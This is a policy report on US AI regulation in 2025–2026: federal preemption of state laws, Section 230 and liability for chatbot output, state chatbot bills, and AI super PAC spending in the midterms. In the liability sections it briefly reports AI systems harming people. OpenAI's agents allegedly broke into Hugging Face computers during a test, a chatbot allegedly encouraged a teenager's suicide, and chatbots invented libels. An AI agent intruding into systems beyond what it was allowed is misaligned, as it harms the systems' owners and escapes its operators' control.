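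The draft's federal rules answered the main complaint against the 2025 moratorium, that it offered nothing in place of state laws. The rules resembled those of California and New York, and the audits went further than either state's. The draft also left states free to regulate how people use AI, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the line between use and development is less clear than it looks. For example, a state might require chatbots to refuse to discuss suicide methods with children. The law seems to concern use if a company can comply by adding a filter to the finished product, but a court might decide that it regulates development if the company has to retrain the model.

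The draft gained few allies. Brad Carson, head of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI safety rules, said it would turn a floor under state laws "into a federal ceiling". His group had already run advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. The trade association NetChoice generally supported the effort but disliked what it called an "aggressive auditing regime". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. According to Hashim's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a victory before the elections. Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical too.

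The three-year limit on preemption was meant to reassure the states, but the tax moratorium shows how easily Congress can renew a temporary ban. The draft would also have ended the authority of the federal office overseeing its rules after three years. If a later Congress renewed the preemption but not the office's authority, states would be barred from acting and the office could no longer oversee the federal rules.

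Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It preempted state law only on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, but they still presented it as a remedy for the patchwork of state laws. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Trahan promised developers "a single, clear national standard", and her co-sponsor Scott Peters contrasted it with "a fifty-state patchwork". The House referred the bill to two committees. Committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

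### After the elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and on November 19 Trahan published a revised plan that calls for "floor preemption". This would override state laws weaker than the federal one but keep those that protect people better. Her updated bill would also put independent evaluators inside the largest laboratories, require reports of near misses, and let the government pause a model if its developer had not dealt with a catastrophic risk. She had accepted a uniform standard in July, when she needed Republican support to pass anything, so the election probably explains more of the change than any argument about a patchwork of state laws.

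A federal floor would remove most of what companies wanted from preemption, because they would still have to meet any stricter state rule, much as they now do with privacy laws. Major technology companies had spent the spring asking Congress for a single nationwide structure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026).

Any bill still needs Trump's signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), written the morning after the vote, Shakeel Hashim expected a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption, in the first months of 2027. He thought Democrats might hold as many as 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. They would then need four Republican senators to end debate on a bill, but 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican House members to override a veto. Hashim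 thought Trump might sign, partly because AI companies were softening their opposition. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, a post for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) instead expected the possibility of a veto to push Congress towards lighter rules.

At the start of December 2026, no federal law preempts state AI laws. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois stand, and Illinois's also requires yearly independent audits. If Congress adopts a floor, someone will have to decide which state laws are more protective than the federal law. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is clearly stricter than the 15-day deadline in the June draft. It would be harder to rank a state law that required fewer audits but made the results public.

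## Who is liable for what AI systems say and do

The preemption debate, over who may write rules for AI companies, is related to a dispute over who is liable when an AI system libels someone, encourages a suicide or helps with a crime. Section 230 settled most such questions in favour of online services, but it covers only material that someone else supplied, and a chatbot writes its own text.

### A law about other people's words

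The limit comes from the word "another", which the 1996 conference committee added to Section 230. Someone who posts a libel on Facebook plainly supplied it. When ChatGPT invents an accusation, the user has only asked a question, while OpenAI built the model and chose how to train it. *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Tran, 2026) points out that the model, not the user or the developer, wrote the specific sentence, and that the model is not a legal person.

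Section 230's sponsors think the law does not protect generative AI applications because they "by definition, create content" (Wyden and Cox, *The authors of Section 230*, 2023). Wyden repeated this at a Cato Institute conference in February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Internet under fire* (2026). He said he and Cox had wanted to help start-ups in 1996 ("We were for the little guys"), but he did not want to extend the same help to AI companies. Courts interpret the text of a law rather than its sponsors' later opinions, but both men have defended Section 230 for decades and had no obvious reason to read it narrowly.

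Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, opposed a blanket rule. She told the conference that it could also affect the ranking, sorting and editing that services have long done to other people's material, according to Medill on the Hill's *As Section 230 turns 30, AI emerges as new fault line* (2026). In *Even If You Hate Both AI And Section 230* (2023), Techdirt says courts have already protected automatic search snippets and autocomplete, and doubts that anyone can draw a line between those and generative AI.

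The two positions are closer than they sound. Miers has a good case if a chatbot accurately condenses a libellous restaurant review, because the reviewer supplied the accusation. But if the chatbot made up the accusation, no one else provided it. Wyden spoke only of content that AI companies generate, which leaves room for this distinction.

The Senate Commerce Committee discussed liability for AI output on March 18, 2026, at a hearing on Section 230's thirtieth anniversary (transcript in Lima-Strong, *Senate Commerce Hearing on 30 Years of Section 230*, 2026). Daphne Keller of Stanford, a former Google lawyer, and Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight First Amendment Institute both opposed repealing the law but treated AI companies' own output as outside it. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation agreed that the law doesn't cover this output, but he wanted Congress to say so in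 statute. In his *Testimony of Brad R. Carson* (2026), he warned that lower courts might otherwise extend the immunity, as the Fourth Circuit did in *Zeran*.

Carson accepted that Facebook is still only a host when a user posts an AI-made image. Senator Ben Ray Luján then asked about Elon Musk using Grok, his company's chatbot, to put someone's face on a naked body. Carson thought Musk would claim some protection, because he owns both Grok and X, the site where the image would appear.

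### What courts have decided

American courts have hardly addressed the question. By April 2026, according to Tran, no AI company had seriously relied on Section 230 in a case about AI-generated text. Tran thinks the companies are avoiding a ruling because a judge who decided that AI output is not speech could also remove their First Amendment defence. That may be true, but OpenAI also had an easier defence when the radio host Mark Walters sued it over ChatGPT falsely linking him to an embezzlement scheme. It won by arguing that nobody could reasonably have taken the output as fact.

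Plaintiffs have mostly avoided the question too, by treating chatbots as defective products, as lawyers did with social media. The best-known case concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who shot himself in 2024 after months of confiding in a Character.AI chatbot. The judge let the case proceed and wrote that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (large language model) are speech. That decision did not settle who was liable, although Tran says the court resolved the matter "cleanly as a design defect". Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, the ABA Journal reported, so no jury or appeals court ruled on the case.

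On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop repeating false statements about a publishing house. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had described the publisher as running subscription scams. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains that German law normally makes a search engine liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. This resembles the distributor rule an American court applied to CompuServe in 1991. The Munich court held Google directly liable instead, because the overview combined its sources into a new account and made claims that appeared on none of the pages it cited.

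The court gave two further reasons. The internet would be unusable without search engines, so they had been exempt from broad monitoring duties, but people can manage without a summary in addition to the links. And if Google were not responsible, the publisher would have nobody to sue, since no website had made the accusation, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*. Google told reporters that the overviews "reflect the information that exists on the web" and that it would appeal, Security Management reported.

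Vetrugno sees German courts converging, because judges in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have accepted similar liability under different laws. The trend is real but not yet settled, because the Munich order is an interim injunction and Germany's Federal Court of Justice has yet to rule on the Hamm case.

### The White House clause on misuse

The White House's March 2026 recommendations to Congress do not mention extending Section 230 to AI, but they include a proposal with a similar purpose, that states "should not be permitted to penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful ..." (quoted in Fox News' *White House unveils its first federal AI framework*). The recommendations would still let states enforce their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety.

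Critics had already called preemption a second Section 230. In *A New Section 230*, Carson (2025) argued that preemption would free AI companies from state liability just as the original law had freed social media companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 29 other groups repeated the comparison in a letter to the Senate that February. In his March testimony, Carson called Section 230 a "meta-law", a law that determines who will govern an industry rather than how. He thinks the first such law for a new technology often becomes the last, because it gives the industry the power to resist corrections. Section 230's history fits this description fairly well, because FOSTA is the only major exception Congress has made since 1996.

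Carson went too far when he told the committee that preemption would stop states from applying their tort law, the law of civil wrongs, to AI. The White House would let states keep most of their general laws. His argument is strongest on the sentence about third parties, which could also block ordinary negligence claims. That sentence has no exception for a developer that knew what a customer was planning and did nothing, the same gap that made *Zeran* so harmful to victims.

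The main reply is that misuse is the user's act. In *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks*, Marar (2026) supports the White House's recommendations, arguing that policy should hold bad actors accountable without undermining innovation. Wyden and Cox made a related point about online services in 2023, when they approvingly cited *Twitter v. Taamneh*. In that case, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that platforms had aided terrorists who posted videos on them, noting that criminals also use mobile phones and email.

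But the platforms won that case without Section 230, as Wyden and Cox also stressed. Ordinary law already protects a company that is remote from a crime. A special shield matters mostly when a court might find the company partly at fault, or when a small company could not afford to keep fighting weak lawsuits. The closest American precedent may be a 2005 law that protects gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes that others commit with their products. Unlike the White House sentence, it has an exception for companies that knowingly break gun sales laws.

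How much the sentence would cover depends on whether a third party broke the law:

| Dispute | Did a third party break the law? | Would the clause protect the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Florida's suit over a campus shooting | Yes, the gunman | Probably, at least for the claims about the shooting |
| The suit over Sewell Setzer's death | No | Probably not |
| Walters's libel suit | No, ChatGPT made up the accusation | Probably not |
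| California's suit over the Hugging Face hack | No, OpenAI's own agents did it | Probably not, though OpenAI could argue that the state was regulating development |

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, according to *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* (Tulfo and Liu, 2026). The state alleges that a 20-year-old asked ChatGPT for advice before killing two people at Florida State University in 2025. The legal question is whether ChatGPT was more like a library book or an accomplice. The White House's wording would keep a court from considering that question.

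The answers are only probable because the wording is loose. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology notes in *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* that the categories closed to the states are broad and leave many questions open. "Penalize" could mean only state fines, or it could include damages won in a private lawsuit.

Tran expects the most immediate effect to be on legislatures. California's SB 243 requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who talk about suicide, which is clearly a rule about design. If a state instead required a company to keep monitoring customers' behavior and adapt its safeguards, the company could argue that the state was punishing it for what customers do. Legislators might therefore write only narrow rules.

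### Google and the chatbot bills

While the White House was writing its recommendations, state legislators were working on bills about chatbots and children. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in six states with a law Oregon had just passed. The bills shared the law's structure, including duties to tell users that a chatbot is not human, prevent responses that encourage suicidal thoughts, and keep sexual content from minors. They also contained similar new limits.

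Five of the six bills exempted chatbots built into another service. This makes sense for a shop's customer-service assistant, which is unlikely to need a suicide protocol. But it could also exempt Google's and Meta's chatbots where they are part of a larger product, while a start-up with a stand-alone chatbot would have to comply. The Little Tech frame would lead one to expect the opposite from industry-backed bills.

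The bills also restricted lawsuits by victims, and the most restrictive let only the state attorney general enforce them. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, said that attorneys general often lack the staff and money to enforce such laws. Virginia's privacy law also lets only the attorney general enforce it.

The last limit concerned what a company has to know about a user's age. In Hawaii the children's rules would apply only if a company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor, and in Arizona only to a minor who held an account. A 13-year-old using a free chatbot without logging in could therefore fall outside Arizona's rules. The trade association Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google and OpenAI, objected to Hawaii's wording because it feared that companies would have to verify ages or collect more data about everyone.

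| Bill | Exempted chatbots inside another service, March 2026 | Google publicly supported it | State had a chatbot law by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona HB 2311 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Colorado HB 1263 | Yes | Not reported | Yes |
| Georgia SB 540 | No | Not reported | Yes |
| Hawaii SB 3001 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Idaho SB 1297 | Yes | Not reported | Yes |
| Nebraska LB 1185 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

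The last column follows the list of 11 states in *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). A Google representative also proposed changes to Hawaii's bill at a hearing on March 18.

The matching exemptions suggest that somebody coordinated the drafting, and Google is a plausible candidate. The evidence is weaker than it was for Virginia's privacy law, whose sponsor said Amazon's lobbyist wrote the first draft. Google and the bills' sponsors did not answer Transformer's questions. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress said he had not seen a model bill, but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when it discussed individual provisions with lawmakers. His account suggests that Google influenced the bills, but not that it wrote them.

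In Colorado, industry supported the chatbot bill and advocates opposed it. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 29. The campaign group Healthier Colorado called it the strongest law of its kind in the country (*Governor Polis Signs Bill to Protect Users from Harms of Conversational AI*, 2026). Another group, Blue Rising, had testified against it (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). The exemptions evidently still mattered in the final text, since two lawyers titled their analysis *Colorado's New Chatbot Law May Be Defined By Its Carveouts* (Fox and Shah, 2026).

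Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, which wanted a different bill in Hawaii, worried that weak laws would let legislators feel they had fixed the problem. A company can gain more from helping to write a modest law than from defeating a strict one, because legislators may then consider the issue settled. In *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, Google also asks for a federal law that would require chatbots to state that they are not sentient and to direct users who mention self-harm to help. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* criticizes the company for proposing a new regulator only for the most advanced models and leaving most other harms to existing law.

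### Proposals to make developers liable

Others have tried to rule out immunity altogether. In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which Hawley's office described in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023). R Street Institute's *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated* objected to the bill's wording, which would have removed protection whenever a claim "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by a service. The criticism was fair, because a social network that used AI to translate a user's libellous post might have become liable for the libel.

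The prediction in R Street's title looks much weaker. Congress did not pass the bill, so the prediction has not been tested directly. But AI companies have grown very quickly since 2023 without any assurance that Section 230 protects them, and the lawmakers who wrote it have said publicly that it does not.

In October 2026 a House Democrat released draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Schonander and MacCarthy's *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (2026) suggested a milder step, stating in law that AI companies are responsible for their products. Schonander used to work for SIIA, the trade association that campaigned for a federal privacy law, so the idea has some appeal beyond the industry's usual critics.

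States have moved faster. In April, 25 of them were considering laws that would expose chatbot companies to civil suits, according to *Citizens Group Says 25 States Are Eyeing AI Chatbot Laws* (Hanson, 2026). California's November suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack relies on older state laws. It avoids the argument about speech because it concerns computers that OpenAI's agents broke into, not anything they wrote to a user. OpenAI also can't argue that a customer misused the product, because it was running the test itself.

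### Children's safety in 1995 and 2026

In 1995 supporters of a ban on indecent material argued that it would protect children, and the online services responded by offering tools to parents. Cox said then that government would step aside and "let parents and individuals control it", a remark that the Maryland radio station WFMD recalled this year. In 2026 large AI companies more often accept that there should be a law on chatbots and children, but argue about whom it covers and who can enforce it.

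The technology explains part of the change. In 1995, parents could use one company's filter to block material that strangers had put online. With a chatbot, the same company produces both the words and the safety settings, so a parent who turns on those settings is relying on the company to restrain its own product.

Some lawmakers have also lost faith in parental tools. At the March hearing, Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called the idea of parents managing their children's settings "a fantasy". Ted Cruz, who chaired the hearing, agreed, saying that when he confiscated his 14-year-old daughter's phone for a month, she had already moved its SIM card to another phone. The White House recommendations still include parental controls, but alongside age checks and features to reduce the risk of self-harm, according to McGuireWoods' *White House Releases AI Legislative Recommendations*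 (2026).

ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) accepts that suicides and violence show a need for rules, but argues that age verification and vague definitions of harm would burden adults. Opponents of the Communications Decency Act won with a similar argument in 1997. It is less likely to succeed now that the Supreme Court has upheld Texas's age checks for pornography sites, although that ruling may not extend to chatbots used for purposes such as homework help. The consumer group Public Knowledge has also warned, in *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, that some of the liability bills could create new problems.

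The largest difference from 1995 is who takes part. No organisation then represented the future victims of what people would post online. The 30 groups that wrote to the Senate in February 2026 included several foundations that parents had named after children who died. In April, families who blame chatbots for harming their children wrote to two Senate committees, urging them to advance strict protections, according to Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026). Their letter arrived the day before one committee was due to take up a bill by Hawley that, as introduced, would ban companion chatbots for minors.

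## Election spending by AI groups, 2025 to 2026

In July 2025 the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws from the tax and spending bill. The next month, investors and executives who wanted a single national rulebook for AI launched a super PAC called Leading the Future to influence the next congressional elections. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. People who wanted stronger rules soon formed their own committees. By November 2026 AI groups had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate races (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

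### Leading the Future

Most of the network's money came from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, its founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found in Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings that they had given the network $125 million. Andreessen Horowitz had also campaigned against California's SB 1047 in 2024.

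The group initially announced larger sums than it had collected. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), but The Texas Tribune put the amount raised in that period at a little more than $50 million. The larger figure probably included pledges and money that affiliated groups held.

The main super PAC passed most of its money to other committees. By early November 2026 it had paid out about $52 million, including $20 million to Think Big, which targets Democratic voters, and $20 million to American Mission, which targets Republicans. It also sent $3 million to a Florida state committee, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an Intercept report that the network routed more than $30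 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

A separate nonprofit, Build American AI, runs advertisements about policy rather than candidates and does not have to name its donors. It planned to spend at least $10 million by the spring of 2026 to promote federal rather than state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*. It later claimed more than 500,000 supporters, and Transformer reported that it had spent at least half a million dollars on advertisements to recruit them. People who sign up through an advertisement may still agree with it, but the total reflects the group's budget more than public enthusiasm. By comparison, opponents of Senator Exon's bill gathered 35,000 signatures in under a month in 1995.

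### The Fairshake model

Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, a super PAC for the cryptocurrency industry. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as raising a very large sum, using it to punish candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and spending on allies or potential allies in both parties. CNBC reported that Fairshake put $200 million into the 2024 elections. Congress then passed a major law on stablecoins, digital tokens that track the value of a currency. President Trump also supported the crypto industry, so the law cannot be credited to Fairshake alone.

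A group like this gains much of its influence from its reputation. Lawmakers who believe it can end their careers may avoid offending it even if it spends nothing against them. Fairshake's best-known example of ending a career was Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, whose 2024 defeat it attributed to its own efforts. It also claimed to have won 91 percent of its races that year.

White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains that Fairshake gets its high win rate by spreading fairly small sums over many races that its candidates would win anyway, which also rewards friendly lawmakers. In 2026 it claimed 86 wins in 93 races. By White's count, its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Brown returned to the Senate even though the industry spent $64 million to keep him out.

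### A divided industry

AI money went to both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future's main rival was Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports state AI laws and opposes blocking them without adequate federal safeguards. Two former members of Congress lead it: Brad Carson, a Democrat who also heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Chris Stewart, a Republican. Like Leading the Future, it finances one super PAC for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. It also finances a bipartisan super PAC, Public First.

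Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million early in 2026 and had doubled that by August, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026). The company barred the group from spending the money on elections, and a spokesman told CNBC it was for educating the public about AI policy. The condition probably made less difference than it seems to, because a gift that pays for public education frees other donations for campaigning. The nonprofit announced that it had raised $80 million by the end of June, and it passed about $24 million to its three super PACs. It does not have to disclose its other donors.

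Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave another $1 million directly to the Public First super PAC. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave it more than $2 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. These OpenAI employees were therefore funding opposition to a network that their company's president had helped finance. John O'Farrell, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and current and former OpenAI employees also supported Guardrails Alliance, which two Democratic organisers founded in June. The group's stated goal was to "make AI money politically toxic".

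Other industry groups concentrated on different elections or on one party:

- Meta's super PACs were prepared to spend $65 million on state candidates who favoured AI, and Meta and Google together created California Leads, a $10 million super PAC for that state's legislative races.
- Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit that Trump's adviser David Sacks backs, pledged around $100 million, according to The Next Web's *AI companies are spending hundreds of millions on the midterms* (2026). It planned to score lawmakers on their support for the president's AI agenda. Executives from Sacks's venture capital firm were among its directors, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, reported.

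The two main networks differed less on policy than their spending against each other suggests. Both accepted some safeguards, including protections for children online. Carson told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive federal law, and Josh Vlasto, who helped run Leading the Future, denied that the group opposed state laws. Both networks supported Byron Donalds, a Republican, for governor of Florida. Leading the Future pledged $5 million, while Public First ran advertisements that cited his apparent opposition to federal preemption.

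### What voters saw

According to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), Leading the Future said it would fight rules that slowed innovation, gave China the lead in AI or kept people from the technology's benefits. Its spokespeople used the patchwork frame with reporters, but voters seldom heard either argument. By August, the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of large technology companies, had collected more than 175 AI super PAC advertisements, most of which did not discuss AI.

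| Candidate | Who paid for the advertisement | What the sponsor wanted | What voters saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Gober, Republican, Texas | American Mission (Leading the Future) | Light regulation and one national rulebook | A "MAGA warrior" |
| Ben McAdams, Democrat, Utah | Think Big (Leading the Future) | Light regulation and one national rulebook | Someone who "fought back against MAGA" |
| Carlos De La Cruz, Republican, Texas | Defending Our Values (Public First) | Stronger AI safety rules | A message supportive of Trump |
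| Colin Allred, Democrat, Texas | Jobs and Democracy (Public First) | Stronger AI safety rules | A message critical of Trump |

The committees' names did not mention AI either. Both networks seem to have concluded that party loyalty moves voters more than technology policy does. More than 75 percent of respondents to a September CNN poll had fears or concerns about AI's growth, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). But AI's unpopularity does not seem to fully explain the pattern, because Public First's advertisements followed it too, although its policies were closer to public opinion.

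The Next Web described the money as meant to buy acceptance of the frame that AI rules should be national and light. That may be true of Build American AI's issue advertisements, but the candidate advertisements mostly left the frame out. A voter who supported Gober because he was a Trump conservative expressed no view about state AI laws. The group's victories are therefore not evidence of public support for its policies, although Gober and his colleagues in Congress would know who had paid for his advertisements.

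Political scientists disagreed about the effect of this spending. Paul Jorgensen of the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley told The Texas Tribune that the money would "absolutely" influence Congress's decisions on AI. Brian Roberts of the University of Texas at Austin thought the groups were mostly helping candidates who already agreed with them.

### The Bores race

The largest fight was over the Democratic primary for a safe Democratic House seat in Manhattan. One candidate, Alex Bores, had co-sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state assembly. Leading the Future pledged in November 2025 to stop him and spent about $8.1 million trying. It attacked him partly over his earlier job at Palantir, a data company whose software immigration agents use. Bores said he had left over the company's immigration work, and one of Palantir's founders, Joe Lonsdale, was a donor to Leading the Future.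 A link to immigration enforcement was likely to hurt Bores more with Democratic primary voters than his support for AI safety testing.

Bores's supporters spent more than twice as much. Three AI-focused committees spent nearly $19 million supporting him, including $13 million from Public First's Jobs and Democracy. In the June primary he finished a close second to Micah Lasher, who won 39 percent of the vote. In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you", Fortune (2026) reported.

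Leading the Future had defeated its target but had not gained an ally, because Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and he supported a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. The group did not publicly celebrate the result.

It is unclear whether the attacks hurt Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 1047, said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future intervened, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin wanted such candidates to succeed, and the $19 million must have helped too. The margin was small enough that the attacks could have cost Bores the seat, but without them he might never have attracted the money and attention that made the race close.

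By July, Leading the Future was citing its support for the signed RAISE Act as proof that it did not oppose all state laws. It had opposed Bores largely because of the stronger version he wanted before Governor Hochul had it weakened. Its position was consistent, but it had spent most of its money against him after those stronger provisions were gone. The campaign makes more sense as a warning to other legislators, and it seems to have failed at that. In Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, Calvin said the group had entered the race as "a genuinely frightening force" and left it without scaring politicians much.

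### Primaries and safe seats

Outside spending is most likely to change the result in a primary, because voters cannot choose by party and many know little about the candidates. In a safe district, the primary winner usually goes on to Congress. By the end of June, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, one had lost and two were still awaiting a vote. Every Public First candidate except Bores had won.

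The money may have helped win some of these races. In Gober's crowded primary for an open Texas seat, American Mission paid for nearly half of the advertising supporting him. But the networks also picked strong candidates. Fox News reported in April that Leading the Future would spend $1.5 million on three Republicans in safe districts, two of whom Trump had already endorsed. A high win rate in such races shows that a group can identify likely winners, as Fairshake does.

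The networks spent $50.7 million on primaries and then cut back sharply. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent.

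### The November results

*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts three competitive general election races in which Leading the Future backed a Republican. The group lost all three. The most expensive was the South Carolina Senate race, where it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Aaron Flint, one of the three Republicans the group had announced in April, lost the race for a Montana seat that Fox News described at the time as reliably Republican.

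The candidates named in Gage's guide, leaving out Leading the Future's safe seats, divide almost perfectly by party:

| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz won | Darline Graham, Aaron Flint and Laurie Buckhout lost |
| Public First | Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks and Scott Wiener won | Pete Ricketts won; Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer and Alex Mealer lost |

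Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, which explains this pattern better than the groups' spending or their positions on AI. In Florida the two networks backed opposing candidates, and Moskowitz, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future, won. The one Republican winner in the table, Ricketts, also had almost $13.5 million in support from the crypto industry. Wiener's San Francisco seat was safe for his party.

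Guardrails Alliance and a similar group, Tomorrow Together, reported a perfect record, with all eleven of their targets losing. That count includes Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups targeted him, so there were ten candidates, nine of them Republicans. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. Public First's Carson nevertheless said his side had shown its "might".

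Analysts agreed that the industry's spending had achieved little but disagreed about how much AI mattered to voters. Hashim concluded that AI had decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. Two days later, he and his colleagues added that it had probably affected issues that did decide votes, including the economy and a sense that government serves the wealthy. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democrats' wins partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim also noted that Democrats had repeatedly signalled that AI was a top priority and that some mentioned it in their victory speeches.

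In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but voters often call an issue important without changing their choice because of it. The ballot measures are more informative because each put one question to voters without a party label. Voters went against data centres in 40 of the 41 measures. However, these measures concerned local land, water and electricity, not safety testing or preemption.

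These results complicate the main criticism of the spending. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) estimated that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits, and argued that this money drowns out ordinary people. In 2026 it did not drown out opposition to data centres, and the spending became an argument against Graham. The criticism is more persuasive for primaries and state legislative races, which attract less attention and fewer rival donors. Hashim expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the industry's committees after November, and Leading the Future would then lose much of the influence it was trying to buy.

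### Compared with 1995

AOL's campaign over the Communications Decency Act depended largely on one lobbyist, Bill Burrington. The older communications industries had much more money, but they took ten years to make the nearly $40 million in political contributions that Common Cause counted. AI groups spent about twice that in one election cycle, although inflation accounts for most of the difference between the two totals.

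Campaign finance law partly explains the change in method. In 1995 a company could not use its own funds for advertisements urging people to vote for or against a federal candidate, and super PACs appeared only after the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision in 2010. Burrington therefore lobbied politicians already in office and won protection for access providers in the final law. Leading the Future tried to change who held office, and by December 2026 Congress had not passed the national rulebook it wanted.

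The AI industry groups also faced organised, well-funded opponents, whereas almost nobody had lobbied against Section 230. Leading the Future raised the most money, but Gage, citing Transformer's campaign finance tracker, reports that groups favouring stronger rules spent $44.4 million on candidates, compared with $27.9 million by the industry's side. Baumgartner and colleagues had seen ordinary lobbying provoke opposition in the same way. Leading the Future says it will continue, with 2028 as its next test.
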